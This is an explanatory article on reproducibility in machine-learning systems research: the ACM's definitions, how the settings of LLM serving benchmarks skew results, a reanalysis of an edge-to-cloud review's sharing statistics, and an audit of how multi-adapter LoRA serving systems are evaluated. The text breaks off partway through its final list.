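# Reproducibility of experiments in machine-learning systems research: access to artifacts, description of the setup and access to results

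## What a reader needs in order to check a machine-learning systems result

Machine-learning systems research studies the software and hardware that train machine-learning models and run them for users. Its researchers write programs that spread training over many chips, compilers that turn a model into machine instructions, and servers that answer users' requests. The field has had its own conference, MLSys, since 2018. *MLSys* (Ratner, Alistarh and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the conference, proposed a field concerned with measures "beyond predictive accuracy", including cost, delay, power and memory use. The conference's 2026 call for papers covers topics from language-model training to storage and specialised chips.

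A typical result in the field is a measurement of speed or cost, which is harder to check than a model's accuracy. Accuracy depends mainly on the model and the test questions, so someone who has both can usually get a similar score on a different computer, but speed depends on the whole setup used to measure it.

Suppose a research group builds a new server for language models and reports that it handles twice as many requests per second as an existing engine at the same delay. The existing engine is the baseline, the system against which the group compares its own. To check the result, a reader needs to know how much of the doubling comes from the group's idea and how much from the test conditions.

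Hardware alone can change which system is fastest. In *Bench360* (2025), a comparison of engines that run language models, the open-source engine SGLang had the highest throughput on two mid-range graphics processors (GPUs), the L4 and the A10, but another engine, vLLM, had the highest on the more powerful A30. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) notes that vLLM's developers have changed one of its default scheduling settings, so a system that beat an old release may not beat a new one. The workload, the stream of requests in the test, also varies. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) gives a median prompt of 928 tokens (words or pieces of words) for chat traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 6,345 for the traffic behind the chatbot Kimi, while the original evaluation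 of vLLM used two sets of requests whose prompts averaged 161 and 19 tokens. The group that built the new server also chose the baseline's settings, and it had every reason to tune its own system carefully but little reason to do the same for the baseline.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The usual vocabulary for checking machine-learning systems results comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes a large share of computing research. In the ACM's vocabulary, an artifact is anything digital that a study used or produced, such as code, data, configuration files or logs. The experimental setup is the hardware, software versions, settings, workload and baselines used for the measurements.

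*KheOps* (Rosendo, Simonin and colleagues, 2023) quotes in full the ACM's definitions of three terms, which differ in who does the measuring and with what setup. Repeatability ("same team, same experimental setup") means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility (different team, same setup) means that outsiders can get the same result by running the authors' own artifacts. Replicability (different team, different setup) means that outsiders can get the same result using artifacts they develop "completely independently".

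Until 2020 the ACM defined the last two terms the other way round. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it explained that the National Information Standards Organization had advised it to follow the usage of other sciences, and that the ACM Publications Board had voted to swap the definitions.

| Term | ACM wording until May 2020 | ACM wording since May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same team, same setup | Same team, same setup |
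| Reproducibility | Different team, different setup | Different team, same setup |
| Replicability | Different team, same setup | Different team, different setup |

The ACM did not change the badges on older papers, so a 2019 paper with the badge "Results Replicated" passed the test that now earns "Results Reproduced". *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces the old wording to an international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, where reproducibility covers changes of place, operator and instrument. *The Dagstuhl Beginners Guide to Reproducibility for Experimental Networking Research* (2019) taught newcomers the old definitions a year before the ACM swapped the two terms.

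The terms are still used inconsistently, even though the definitions have changed. Rosendo and colleagues give the current definitions but then explain reproducibility as outsiders "using their own artifacts", which is the older meaning. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* project uses "repeatable" for research that other people can rerun, which fits neither the old definitions nor the current ones. A reader in doubt does better to ignore the label and ask who redid the work and whose artifacts they used. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) used much the same questions to sort the competing terms in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*.

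The ACM's full wording also requires the same measurement "with stated precision", because speeds never repeat exactly. Anwar and Keshvadi ran one engine with an identical configuration on two separately built clusters, some days apart, and nine measures of delay differed by 0.5 to 11.7%. If the invented group reran its own test and got 1.9 instead of 2, that should be acceptable. A second team that runs the group's code on another GPU and gets 1.5 is a harder case. It falls between the ACM's definitions, since the team used the group's artifacts on a different setup. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction between reproducing an outcome (adequately similar results) and reproducing an interpretation (the same conclusion from different results). By that distinction, the second team has reproduced the conclusion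 that the new server is faster, but not the doubling in speed.

### Rerunning and reimplementing

A study can be rerun with its original artifacts, or reimplemented by rebuilding the method from the paper without the original code. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, divides its papers the same way. Its "run" papers come with code, data and trained model weights, while its "reimplement" papers come with no code but use public datasets.

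A rerun checks a reported number more closely than a new implementation does, but it repeats any mistakes in the original experiment. Suppose the invented group's load generator, the program that sends the test requests, counts failed requests as completed ones. A rerun will show the same doubling. People who write their own load generator would probably expose the error. If they also find the doubling, their result is better evidence than a rerun that the idea works in general.

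A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret. If the rebuilt server is no faster, the original result may be wrong, the paper may lack a necessary detail, or the second team may be worse engineers. This is a serious problem in systems research because much of the speed comes from engineering. Agrawal and colleagues cite NanoFlow, a serving system whose developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of earlier engines. The developers' follow-up tests showed that the central idea contributed only 16% in isolation and that general engineering supplied most of the gain. Somebody who rebuilt only the idea would miss most of the speed-up, even though the original measurement was sound.

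In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) count running the code as a reproduction only if the checker compares the results with the published ones. They do not count a coding agent's translation of the original code into another language as a replication. Such a translation would carry over the original's design choices, and perhaps its errors.

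### Checking the server, from the paper alone to the logs

A review of edge-to-cloud experiments scored papers only on whether they provided their code, a full description of their setup and their raw results. Each of these gives a sceptical reader of the server paper another way to check its result.

A reader who has only the paper can still check how it measures delay. Some research groups divide a request's total time by the number of tokens in the answer, which can hide a long wait. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two requests that each wait 10 seconds before the server starts on them and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. The request with a 10-token answer scores 1.02 seconds per token, and the one with a 1,000-token answer scores 0.03. They reviewed twelve published serving systems, including Sarathi-Serve, which several of the reviewers built. In their judgement,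 nine used measures that could hide waits or stalls in such ways, and nine were tested on too narrow a workload. The reviewers also converted LoongServe's published figures back into waiting times and got thousands of seconds before the first word of an answer, far too long for interactive use. A careful reader can therefore find from the paper alone that a speed claim is ambiguous or irrelevant to users, but needs more than the paper to find that it is false.

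**The code.** The sceptic can run the new server, but reading the scripts that start the baseline may reveal a problem sooner, and it needs no GPU. Agrawal and colleagues found that the original vLLM experiments used a fixed batch size of 8, with no search for the baselines' best configuration. The vLLM paper did not mention this, and they learned it only from the artifact. If the invented group had capped the existing engine in a similar way, the claimed doubling might be a result of the cap. These checks depend on which code the group released. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) points out that partial releases often allow readers to reproduce only a fraction of the experiments. Releasing the server without its load generator and baseline scripts would leave readers in that position.

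A reader who runs the code on their own machine may still get a speedup of 1.3 instead of the reported 2, and cannot tell from the code whether the paper is wrong or the difference comes from the machine.

To check a performance comparison, a reader needs the full setup, including any settings left at their defaults. Anwar and Keshvadi ran vLLM and SGLang with the same model on the same type of GPU, an L4 with 24 GB of memory, and sent both engines identical requests. With 8,192-token prompts and default settings, vLLM's median time to the first token was 64 times SGLang's. The engines' defaults differed in chunked prefill as well as in caching, the popular explanation for SGLang's lead, which lets it reuse work when many prompts begin with the same text. A server must process a whole prompt before it can write an answer, and processing a long prompt in one step stalls every other user's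 answer. Chunked prefill splits that step into pieces. SGLang 0.4.1 turns it on for any GPU with less than 25 GB of memory, while vLLM 0.6.3 turns it on only when the operator sets the limit for a prompt and its answer above 32,768 tokens in total. The limit in this experiment was 16,384, so SGLang used chunked prefill and vLLM did not.

Anwar and Keshvadi then turned it on for vLLM and changed nothing else. The 64-fold gap in delay fell to about 4-fold. Near the load at which vLLM could no longer keep up, SGLang's lead in throughput fell from 22% to under 5%, which they express as the removal of 78% of the gap. The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, because the gaps are ratios:

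share removed = ln(default gap ÷ matched gap) ÷ ln(default gap)

A statement such as "we ran both engines with default settings" would have left all of this out. The reader needs to know the GPU, the software releases, the length limit, and the settings recorded in each engine's start-up log, which can differ from the options the experimenter typed. The experiment covers one GPU type and one model, with three runs per condition and synthetic prompts, and current vLLM releases turn on chunked prefill wherever they can. The exact percentages will not carry over to today's engines, but comparing engines at their default settings can still mislead.

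A log of every request's arrival time and first-token time lets a reader recompute the delay in any form, not only the one the paper reports. At a light load in Anwar and Keshvadi's default comparison, the engines' median delays differed by only 9%, but at the 95th percentile, the delay that one request in twenty exceeds, vLLM was eight times slower. A reader given only the medians would miss that difference.

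Logs also show whether a queue was growing. With chunked prefill on in both engines, and requests arriving slightly faster than vLLM could finish them, vLLM completed only 4.4% fewer requests than SGLang, yet its median delay was 12 times as long. Requests had been piling up. If δ is the shortfall in throughput and T the length of the run, a request that arrives halfway through waits roughly

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × T ÷ 2

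For a shortfall of 4.4% and a run of 600 seconds, the formula gives a delay of about 14 seconds, and twice that for a run twice as long. It overestimated the measured delays by a factor of 1.6 on average, because in this workload a slow server also holds back its own later requests. Even so, a delay measured near a server's limit depends partly on how long the run lasted. A sceptical reader would see waits lengthen in the logs from the start of the run to the end.

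Separate logs for each run also help, because they show how much the results vary. At one load, vLLM's median delay was 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds in three runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines when requests arrive and what they contain. A group that ran its test once, or published only its best run, could truthfully report almost any of these figures.

### Reasons for sharing and for withholding

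Checks of this kind find errors, and Albertoni and colleagues add that reproducible work also gives later researchers a foundation and lets engineers learn a method's limits before they rely on it. In systems research, later work usually begins with a comparison. If the invented group releases its server, the next group can run it beside its own design on the same machine. Otherwise the next group must copy a number from a different machine or build an imitation, which may be slower than the original. Companies also use published benchmarks to choose engines and decide how many GPUs to buy, as Anwar and Keshvadi note. Sharing code and data seems to help others reproduce results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), 86% of the studies that shared both proved reproducible.

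Researchers have several reasons for withholding artifacts. Releasing code means cleaning, documenting and maintaining it, as *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) notes, and the pressure to publish leaves little time for that. AcaWiki's *Repeatability in computer systems research* records that when systems researchers were asked for their code, their answers included that it was never meant for release, or that the one student who knew where it was had left. Companies keep code and data from competitors, and they are also cautious about releasing trained models because, as *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP* (2026) explains, these encode patterns from private data. Some results need industrial hardware that most researchers cannot get, so a release would let few people check them. Releasing artifacts also brings little credit. MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* makes its check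 of artifacts optional, with no effect on whether a paper is accepted, and López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study in which such checks generally brought papers no extra visibility. *The Scientific Method in Practice*, a survey of people who attended a leading machine-learning conference, found that people shared mostly because of community norms and withheld mostly because of private incentives.

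*Let's Strengthen Verifiability* rejects lack of time to polish the code as a reason for not releasing it. It also argues that if a paper contains enough detail for a competitor to rebuild the method, keeping the code secret gains a company only a little time, and if it does not, the paper has little scientific value. This argument applies less cleanly to a server, because a paper can describe the scheduling idea well enough for anyone to rebuild it and still leave out the engineering that produced most of the speed. A competitor could then confirm the idea but not reproduce the reported speed.

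## A review that scored edge-to-cloud papers on three criteria

In *Distributed Intelligence on the Edge-to-Cloud Continuum*, Rosendo, Costan and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers on splitting machine learning and data analysis between edge devices and the cloud. They noted what each paper shared, which is one way to estimate how often researchers withhold their artifacts. Edge devices are the computers closest to where data is produced, such as cameras, phones, sensors and small boards like the Raspberry Pi.

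*E2Clab* (Rosendo, Silva and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a typical experiment in this field. The experiment uses a network of surveillance cameras to find the most crowded part of a public space. Software counts the people in each video frame and compares the counts from all the cameras. The counting can run on gateways near the cameras or on servers in the cloud, and the experiment measures delay and throughput for both arrangements. The results depend on the machines, the network between them, the frame rate and the memory each program may use.

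The 2022 article mainly catalogues software, learning methods, simulators and testbeds (collections of machines for running experiments). The scoring of reproducibility takes up only a few paragraphs of its 32 pages.

### Choosing the papers

The reviewers searched for articles published between January 2016 and August 2021 that contained the terms "IoT" (the internet of things, meaning physical objects with sensors and network connections), "big data" and "stream processing" (analysing data as it arrives). Each article also had to contain either "edge" or "fog" (machines between the edge and the cloud), and either "learning" or "intelligence".

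The search returned 1,159 articles from five databases: 325 from IEEE Xplore, 290 from Springer Link, 242 from ScienceDirect, 206 from the ACM and 96 from USENIX, whose conferences publish much systems research. The USENIX search covered only five conferences and workshops. The reviewers read the abstract and conclusions of each article and kept 69, about 6%. Of these, 24 dealt with machine learning, 16 with data analytics and 29 with both. No article from 2016 passed the screening, so the sample runs from 2017 to 2021.

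In a later step, which they call quality evaluation, the reviewers checked only whether each paper was on topic. That suits a study of reporting habits, since keeping only papers with careful experiments would have made the field look better than it is.

The reviewers read the 69 papers in full and filled in a form for each, with fields for title, year, database, venue, contributions, software frameworks, experimental approach and open challenges. The form had no field for artifacts, setup or results. The article does not explain how the team recorded its scores on these three criteria or whether a second person checked them, so we cannot tell how often two readers would have disagreed about a "partial" score.

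### The scoring scheme

Rosendo and colleagues define access to artifacts as a public repository with the things used to run the experiments, such as datasets, code, applications and configuration files. The experimental setup is a description of the hardware, software and network configuration. Access to results means a public repository with log files, measurements collected during the run, monitoring data or the code that draws the charts. (Most people would call that last item an artifact.)

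| Criterion | Met in full | Met in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to artifacts | 8% (all artifacts) | 24% (a few artifacts, not all) | 68% |
| Experimental setup | 76% (detailed, in a section of its own) | 21% | 3% (too little information) |
| Access to results | 5% | no such level | 95% |

The 8% is 100% minus the two figures the reviewers report for artifacts. They do not report how many papers met all three criteria, but the share cannot be more than the 5% that published their results.

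The three criteria come from *E2Clab*, a paper that some of the reviewers had published two years earlier. It introduced a framework for running edge-to-cloud experiments, with a method that consists of giving access to artifacts, defining the experimental environment and giving access to results. The review also recommends further work on tools of this kind. This overlap does not make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want the scores for individual papers, which the article does not publish.

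### The number of papers behind the percentages

The reviewers say they scored each of the 69 selected articles, but 69 cannot be the base of every percentage in the text. Of the seven percentages, only 68% and 3% are possible with 69 papers. The reported 24% is impossible because 16 papers are 23% and 17 are 25%. The same is true of 76%, because 52 papers are 75% and 53 are 77%.

The smallest base that gives all seven is 38. Bases of 62, 63 and 66 also work, but they are much less likely because many of the 69 papers are surveys or architecture proposals with no experiment to score.

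A later paper, *KheOps*, gives a different number. Its caption for what appears to be the same chart refers to "the 34 studies in our survey". The 2022 article also lists 34 papers in its chart of testbed sizes.

| Criterion | Reported | Out of 38 | Out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts: none, some, all | 68%, 24%, (8%) | 26, 9, 3 papers: 68%, 24%, 8% | 23, 8, 3 papers: 68%, 24%, 9% |
| Setup: detailed, partial, too little | 76%, 21%, 3% | 29, 8, 1 papers: 76%, 21%, 3% | 26, 7, 1 papers: 76%, 21%, 3% |
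| Results: none, public | 95%, 5% | 36, 2 papers: 95%, 5% | 32, 2 papers: 94%, 6% |

If the total is 34 papers, the percentages for artifacts and setup still match, but those for results are off by a percentage point. Loose rounding could explain the difference. The testbed chart divides its 34 papers into groups of 24, 7 and 3, which are 71%, 21% and 9%, but the review reports 70%, 20% and 10%. Another table lists 15 of 24 papers as 58%, when the correct figure is 62.5%.

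The article's other tables do not establish the exact base. They summarise the experiments of 36 papers, but three of these are missing from the testbed chart, and the chart includes one paper that is not among the 69. The base is therefore probably between 34 and 38. Whichever number is right, two papers published their results and three shared all their artifacts.

Two papers are very few, and a slightly different sample could easily have contained none or five. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a share measured in a small sample, is

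(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of papers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 papers out of 38, p is 0.053 and the formula gives 0.094 ± 0.079, or roughly 1.5% to 17%. With 34 papers the range is 1.6% to 19%.

The same formula gives 3% to 21% for papers that shared all their artifacts and 61% to 87% for papers with a detailed setup section. The sample is large enough to show that researchers describe their setup far more often than they share complete artifacts or results, but too small to show whether they share complete artifacts more often than results. These ranges account only for chance and assume the papers were drawn at random from similar work. The papers came from a keyword search, which is not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is wider.

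### The size of the experiments

The reviewers also counted the machines or devices used in each paper. They report that 70% of the papers used at most five, 20% used between 6 and 19, and 10%, or three papers, used 20 or more. One of these three tested a system called Fed4Edge on 85 Raspberry Pis. The other two came from the reviewers' own project. They are the E2Clab paper, which used 35 machines of Grid'5000, a large French testbed for computing research, and a follow-up about tuning applications with E2Clab. Without scores for individual papers, a reader cannot tell whether the project also produced one of the two papers that published their results.

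Rosendo and colleagues conclude that researchers should test distributed systems at larger scale, since a method that works on five devices may fail on hundreds. Small testbeds are also easier for others to rebuild, though the review does not discuss this. Most of these experiments needed a handful of cheap boards and perhaps a server or some rented cloud machines, which another laboratory could probably obtain, so a lack of equipment among readers does not explain why two thirds of the papers shared nothing.

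### What a reader of papers cannot see

The reviewers checked whether repositories existed but did not run the code, so a paper whose code no longer compiles can score as well as one whose code works at the first attempt. *StorRep* (2026) applied a stricter test to 195 artifacts from a decade of papers on solid-state drives and found that only one (0.5%) met all six of its criteria for reproducibility. That figure cannot be used to correct the review's 8%, because storage research is a different field and most artifacts will fail any test that requires six conditions at once. It does suggest that a complete repository is not enough to make an experiment reproducible.

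The scheme also doesn't account for links that stop working. In *Sampling in Cloud Benchmarking*, Akbari and Hauswirth (2025) reviewed 115 performance studies from 68 cloud-computing papers published between 2019 and 2023, two of which already had broken links. They recommend repositories that issue permanent links. The scheme can also err in the other direction, because it gives no credit for code that authors send on request. Some of the papers in the 68% may therefore describe work that a determined reader could still rerun.

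The setup score is the most lenient of the three. It depends on whether a paper describes its setup in detail in a separate section. The definition gives hardware, software and network configuration as examples but does not mention the number of runs, the workload or the baseline's settings. A paper could name the GPU, the model and both software releases and earn the top score without mentioning the chunked-prefill setting behind most of the delay gap that Anwar and Keshvadi measured.

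The reviewers' tables suggest how much the descriptions vary. For the 17 machine-learning experiments, entries in the hardware column range from an exact processor model with its memory size to "Apple devices", though the reviewers may have shortened some of them. Four of the 17 rows list the dataset as "not informed".

Reviewers who ask a narrower question about the setup find more gaps. In 56 of 115 studies, Akbari and Hauswirth could not determine how many times the benchmark had been run. Cloud performance fluctuates, so the number of runs affects how far a reader can trust the result. A survey in *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2019) found most cloud performance studies "severely underspecified". A large majority repeated their experiments only 3 to 10 times and did not assess how much the results varied.

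*E2Clab* sets a much higher standard for describing an experiment than the review. A description should include every service in the system and its settings, the layer where each one runs, the network conditions between them, and the order in which everything starts. For the surveillance cameras, that would include the frame rate, the length of video that a gateway processes at a time and the memory reserved for the processing software. Many of the papers in the 76% would probably leave out some of this, but the published scores don't show how many.

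The sample is also narrow. The search would miss a paper about machine learning on phones that never used the phrase "big data", and the five databases do not include the proceedings of MLSys. TensorFlow was the most common software in the machine-learning experiments, and the models were mostly small ones such as AlexNet and support vector machines. The review ends before today's language-model servers appeared. Later work, such as an audit of systems for serving fine-tuned language models from 2022 to 2026, addresses similar questions about them.

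The negative findings are more certain than the positive ones. If a paper offers no repository, an outsider cannot rerun the experiment without the authors' help, and further testing would not change that.

### Why setup descriptions score so much better

Part of the gap between the setup and artifact scores comes from the scoring rules, which give a paper full marks for describing its setup in detail but require it to share every artifact. Even if partial sharing or description counts as success, 32% of papers shared artifacts, while 97% at least partly described their setup.

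Much of the rest probably depends on where the information goes. A setup description takes up a few paragraphs of the paper, and the referees who decide on publication will notice if it is missing. Code and log files belong in a repository that the authors must prepare separately, so a referee can read the paper without noticing their absence. The review mentions that journals and conferences had begun to award badges for artifacts, but such checks usually come after acceptance, when the authors have already received most of the credit for the paper.

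Researchers disagree about how much effort sharing takes. In *KheOps*, Rosendo, Simonin and colleagues argue that researchers do not support reproducibility properly because the work is complex. An edge-to-cloud experiment involves configuring several kinds of machine and the networks between them, repeating the runs, and packaging everything for others to use. Akbari and Hauswirth take nearly the opposite view, that publishing benchmarks and data "requires minimal effort and cost". Each has a point about a different kind of material. Deployment code for a particular mixture of cameras, gateways and servers is hard to adapt for use elsewhere. Log files already exist by the time researchers draw their charts, and uploading them takes little more than a short note on what the columns mean.

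Only 5% of the papers published their results, while 32% shared at least some artifacts. Effort doesn't explain this gap well, because results should be the easiest thing to share. A better explanation is that nobody asks for logs. Later researchers can use shared code, which may earn its authors citations. Log files mainly let someone check the authors' figures, and sharing them brings the authors little except the risk that a reader finds a mistake.

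Some of the artifacts are missing because the data is confidential. One of the reviewed papers used models trained on data from a large electric-vehicle company, and another, on face recognition, used a private dataset. But confidentiality is less of a reason to withhold a record of how long each request took.

The cloud-benchmarking study also suggests that researchers share less when sharing takes a separate step. Akbari and Hauswirth found that 71 of their 115 studies (61.7%) gave access to their benchmarks, far more than the review's figures for artifacts. But 59 of those 71 used an open-source or standard benchmark that anyone could already obtain. Of the other 56 studies, only 12 (21%) made their benchmarks available. A study could also give access to its benchmark and still keep its own system private.

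Their figure for results is 17 of 115 studies, or 14.8%. That is nearly three times the review's 5%, but its Wilson interval, about 9% to 22%, overlaps with the review's, so the underlying rates may be similar. The true interval is somewhat wider because some of the 115 studies come from the same paper, and authors who publish one set of data are likely to publish the others.

Rosendo and colleagues conclude that the field needs rigorous experimental methods and software that manages the whole experiment, such as E2Clab. Such software would help with artifacts, which are hard to provide. For access to results, their figures give at least as much support to a simpler remedy. A conference could require authors to deposit the log files behind each chart when they submit the paper.

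## An audit of 62 systems for serving fine-tuned language models

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) covers 62 systems, dated 2022 to November 2026, for running many fine-tuned variants of one language model on the same GPUs. Kliukovkin asked much the same questions about papers on this newer problem as Rosendo and colleagues did in their edge-to-cloud review, and also recorded what developers compared each system with, which they did not.

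### Adapters, merged and unmerged

A company that wants a slightly different model for each customer could train and store a full copy for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper. It leaves the large weight matrix W in each layer alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product corrects it. For an input x, the layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

A and B together form the adapter, and the small dimension they share is its rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, W has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

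A server can use an adapter in two ways. In merged serving, it adds BA to W in advance. Requests then need no extra computation, but every variant needs its own full copy of the model, and requests for different variants cannot share a batch. In unmerged serving, the server keeps one copy of W and computes BAx separately, so one batch can hold requests for many variants. This adds only about 3% more arithmetic at rank 64, but the GPU does it in separate small programs, which add their own delays. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that one adapter added 42–55% to a layer's time on Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs when vLLM served a single request, even after they had tuned vLLM's adapter code. Most of the 62 systems try to reduce either this delay or the far greater memory use of merged serving.

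### How the papers were coded

Kliukovkin began with three well-known systems (Punica, S-LoRA and dLoRA), followed references forwards and backwards, and searched publishers' sites by keyword. As a check, Kliukovkin then ran nine fixed searches of a preprint server, which found 38 systems that belonged in the study. The first search had missed four of these, about a tenth. The final set has 38 peer-reviewed papers, 22 preprints and 2 workshop papers.

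Kliukovkin recorded the same 25 fields for each system, including the number and rank of the adapters, whether the adapters were trained or filled with random numbers, the source of the requests, the baselines with their configurations and versions, the hardware, the headline claim and the link to the code. Kliukovkin used a large language model to help extract the fields and checked the final table.

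In a second pass, Kliukovkin reread the latest version of 52 papers and checked every field. This changed at least one field in about nine out of ten records, most often the headline claim, the number of adapters or the list of baselines. Three of the original records came from outdated versions of the papers. Kliukovkin reports only the fields that survived the second pass, but did not measure how many errors remain in them. Kliukovkin did both passes with help from a language model, so the second was not independent. The other ten records had only one pass, and if they resemble the rest, most contain at least one mistake. However, a wrong adapter count would not affect the figures for code.

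Some records are based on partial readings of the papers. Kliukovkin read four of the eleven pages of one paper, read two others through a tool that summarises pages, and did not finish the appendices of fifteen. Another six papers, all published by the IEEE or the ACM, were behind paywalls or blocked automated access, so the study under-represents those publishers. Kliukovkin has released the coded records and the second-pass corrections, so others can check individual scores.

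### The code that outsiders can get

For each system, Kliukovkin followed the links in the paper or, if there were none, searched for the system's name and the paper's title. Kliukovkin found a repository or an artifact record that could be inspected for 24 of the 62 systems (39%). Two more papers link to archives that Kliukovkin did not open, and two systems exist only as a modified branch of an engine or a draft change to one. Kliukovkin found no code for the remaining 34 (55%), although at least five of their papers contain a promise to release it.

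A repository does not always contain a usable system. Kliukovkin did not build or run any of the systems, but examined 19 of the repositories closely. Ten of the 19 had changed in the previous twelve months. Fourteen had an introductory page clear enough to classify, and only four of those pages explain how to start a server that accepts requests over a network. The other ten of the 14 hold GPU code, scripts or test programs.

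S-LoRA, published in 2024, is the most popular research baseline and one of the oldest. Developers compared 39 of the systems with at least one other serving system, and 16 of those with S-LoRA. S-LoRA's developers last updated its code in January 2024, and the repository's owner made it read-only on 2 December that year. The installation instructions require PyTorch 2.0.1 or older, and the roadmap includes cleaning up the scripts for reproducing the results. The owners of Punica, another baseline from 2024, have also archived its repository.

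Researchers who want to compare a new system with S-LoRA may therefore have to adapt it, and they do so in different ways. Some run the released code, while others rebuild it inside vLLM or borrow only its method of splitting adapters across GPUs. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a port of S-LoRA, a version adapted to a newer engine. The port reached 0.77 times the throughput of vLLM on one model and 1.34 times on another, while the S-LoRA paper reported up to 4 times. A reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the port, but much of it probably comes from changes in vLLM. When S-LoRA appeared, vLLM had no support for adapters, so S-LoRA's developers tested vLLM by merging each adapter into a separate copy of the model and running the copies side by side.

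### Five baselines called "vLLM"

Developers used vLLM as a baseline for 27 of the 39 systems. Kliukovkin found that the name "vLLM" covered at least five configurations. Three papers used two configurations each, so the counts for each configuration add up to 30.

| What "vLLM" was | Papers | What a speed-up over it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own support for many adapters | 17 | An improvement on the existing engine |
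| Adapters merged into the model | 6 | The cost of storing, swapping or re-merging models |
| The base model with no adapters | 3 | The new system's batching, against a baseline that does no adapter work |
| vLLM beside separate fine-tuning software | 3 | The gain from running training and serving together |
| A model-swapping server built on vLLM | 1 | The gain from compressing full fine-tuned models |

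Kliukovkin does not blame the developers. The earliest could not test against vLLM's adapter support because it did not exist yet, and those who combined training with serving were studying a different question. But the shared name makes their results look comparable.

The version matters too, because 25 of the 62 systems are modifications of vLLM, in releases from 0.1.3 to 0.30. Over that period vLLM gained its own adapter support, with GPU code derived from Punica. Yet Kliukovkin found a stated version or code revision for a baseline in only 11 of the 39 papers.

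Peer-reviewed papers gave a version less often than preprints and workshop papers did (4 of 25 against 7 of 14). The gap also appears among papers dated 2026, so it is not explained by the fact that preprints tend to be newer. For that year, Kliukovkin's table shows a version for 1 of the 7 peer-reviewed papers and 6 of the 11 preprints. These are small numbers, and some versions may be in the appendices that Kliukovkin did not finish reading. Still, referees evidently do not insist on a version number, even though it takes one line to supply.

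### Three speed-ups that cannot be ranked

*dLoRA* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest throughput gain over vLLM in the study, up to 57.9 times. The abstract says only "compared to vLLM", but the baseline was a set of separate vLLM servers, each running a full copy of the model with one adapter merged in. The 57.9 comes from a test with 32 variants of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. Each copy needed four GPUs, so only eight copies fitted in GPU memory at a time, and the baseline had to keep swapping them. In a test with 128 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model, all the copies fitted and the gain was at most 10.6 times. Much of the 57.9-fold gain therefore reflects the time the baseline spent moving whole models in and out of memory, which vLLM avoids now that it can share one model among many adapters.

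Li and colleagues report that LoRazor achieves a gain of up to 3.02 times over vLLM 0.30 with its own adapter support, which is a strong baseline. The test used 128 adapters, but these were 32 copies each of four trained adapters, which the server treated as distinct. With only the four, the gain on the same model was 1.12 times. Part of the gain comes from LoRazor no longer applying the adapter partway through some answers, which lowered accuracy by an average of 2.89% relative to the full adapter.

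Tran and Yu report gains of only 5% to 9% for EpiLoRA, with 32 adapters, on seven of the nine combinations of GPU and model that they tested. Their baseline was also vLLM's own adapter support, in version 0.28, but they tuned its GPU code first. Li and colleagues compared LoRazor with vLLM's default, and their breakdown shows how much such tuning can matter. Changing how the GPU code divides up its matrices, with none of LoRazor's new ideas, raised throughput by 19% on one model and 22% on the other, at least twice the gain reported for EpiLoRA on those seven combinations. Tran and Yu could probably have reported a larger gain if they had not tuned the baseline.

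Li and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this breakdown, because it separates the effect of the engineering from that of the idea. Agrawal and colleagues list failing to separate the two among the common faults in evaluations of language-model servers.

So the order 57.9, 3.02, 1.09 does not show which system is fastest, and the figures also measure different things. For dLoRA, throughput is the highest load at which the average delay stays below half a second per output token. LoRazor's headline figure is the rate at which the server processes requests that are all waiting at the start.

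An outsider could settle the order of the three systems by running them on one machine, against one version of vLLM, with the same requests. But Kliukovkin found only a May 2024 snapshot of dLoRA's artifacts and no code for LoRazor or EpiLoRA. The outsider would have to rebuild those two from their papers, and a poor rebuild could change the order again. This is why developers so often compare their work with the engine they modified instead of with each other's systems.

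### No public record of which adapters people use

Even with all the code, researchers would lack a realistic workload. Testing a multi-adapter server requires requests that each specify an adapter. The result depends on how popular each adapter is, because the server can process requests together if most users want the same few adapters. Li and colleagues found that LoRazor's gain on the model Mistral-7B was 3.02 times when every adapter received an equal share of the requests, but 2.24 times when 24 of the 128 adapters received about 80% of them.

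The mix of adapter ranks also affects latency. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) measured the time to first token for requests to a rank-8 adapter. At the 95th percentile, it was 84% longer when the server also handled requests for a rank-128 adapter than when it handled only rank-8 requests.

Kliukovkin found no public trace (a record of real requests) from a language-model service that shows which adapter each request used. Researchers therefore make up the popularity of adapters in various ways:

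- For 24 of the 62 systems, developers generated all their requests artificially, with a popularity curve of their own choosing.
- For six, they took logs of small programs running on Microsoft's Azure cloud and treated each program as an adapter.
- For four, they took logs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and treated each chatbot as an adapter.
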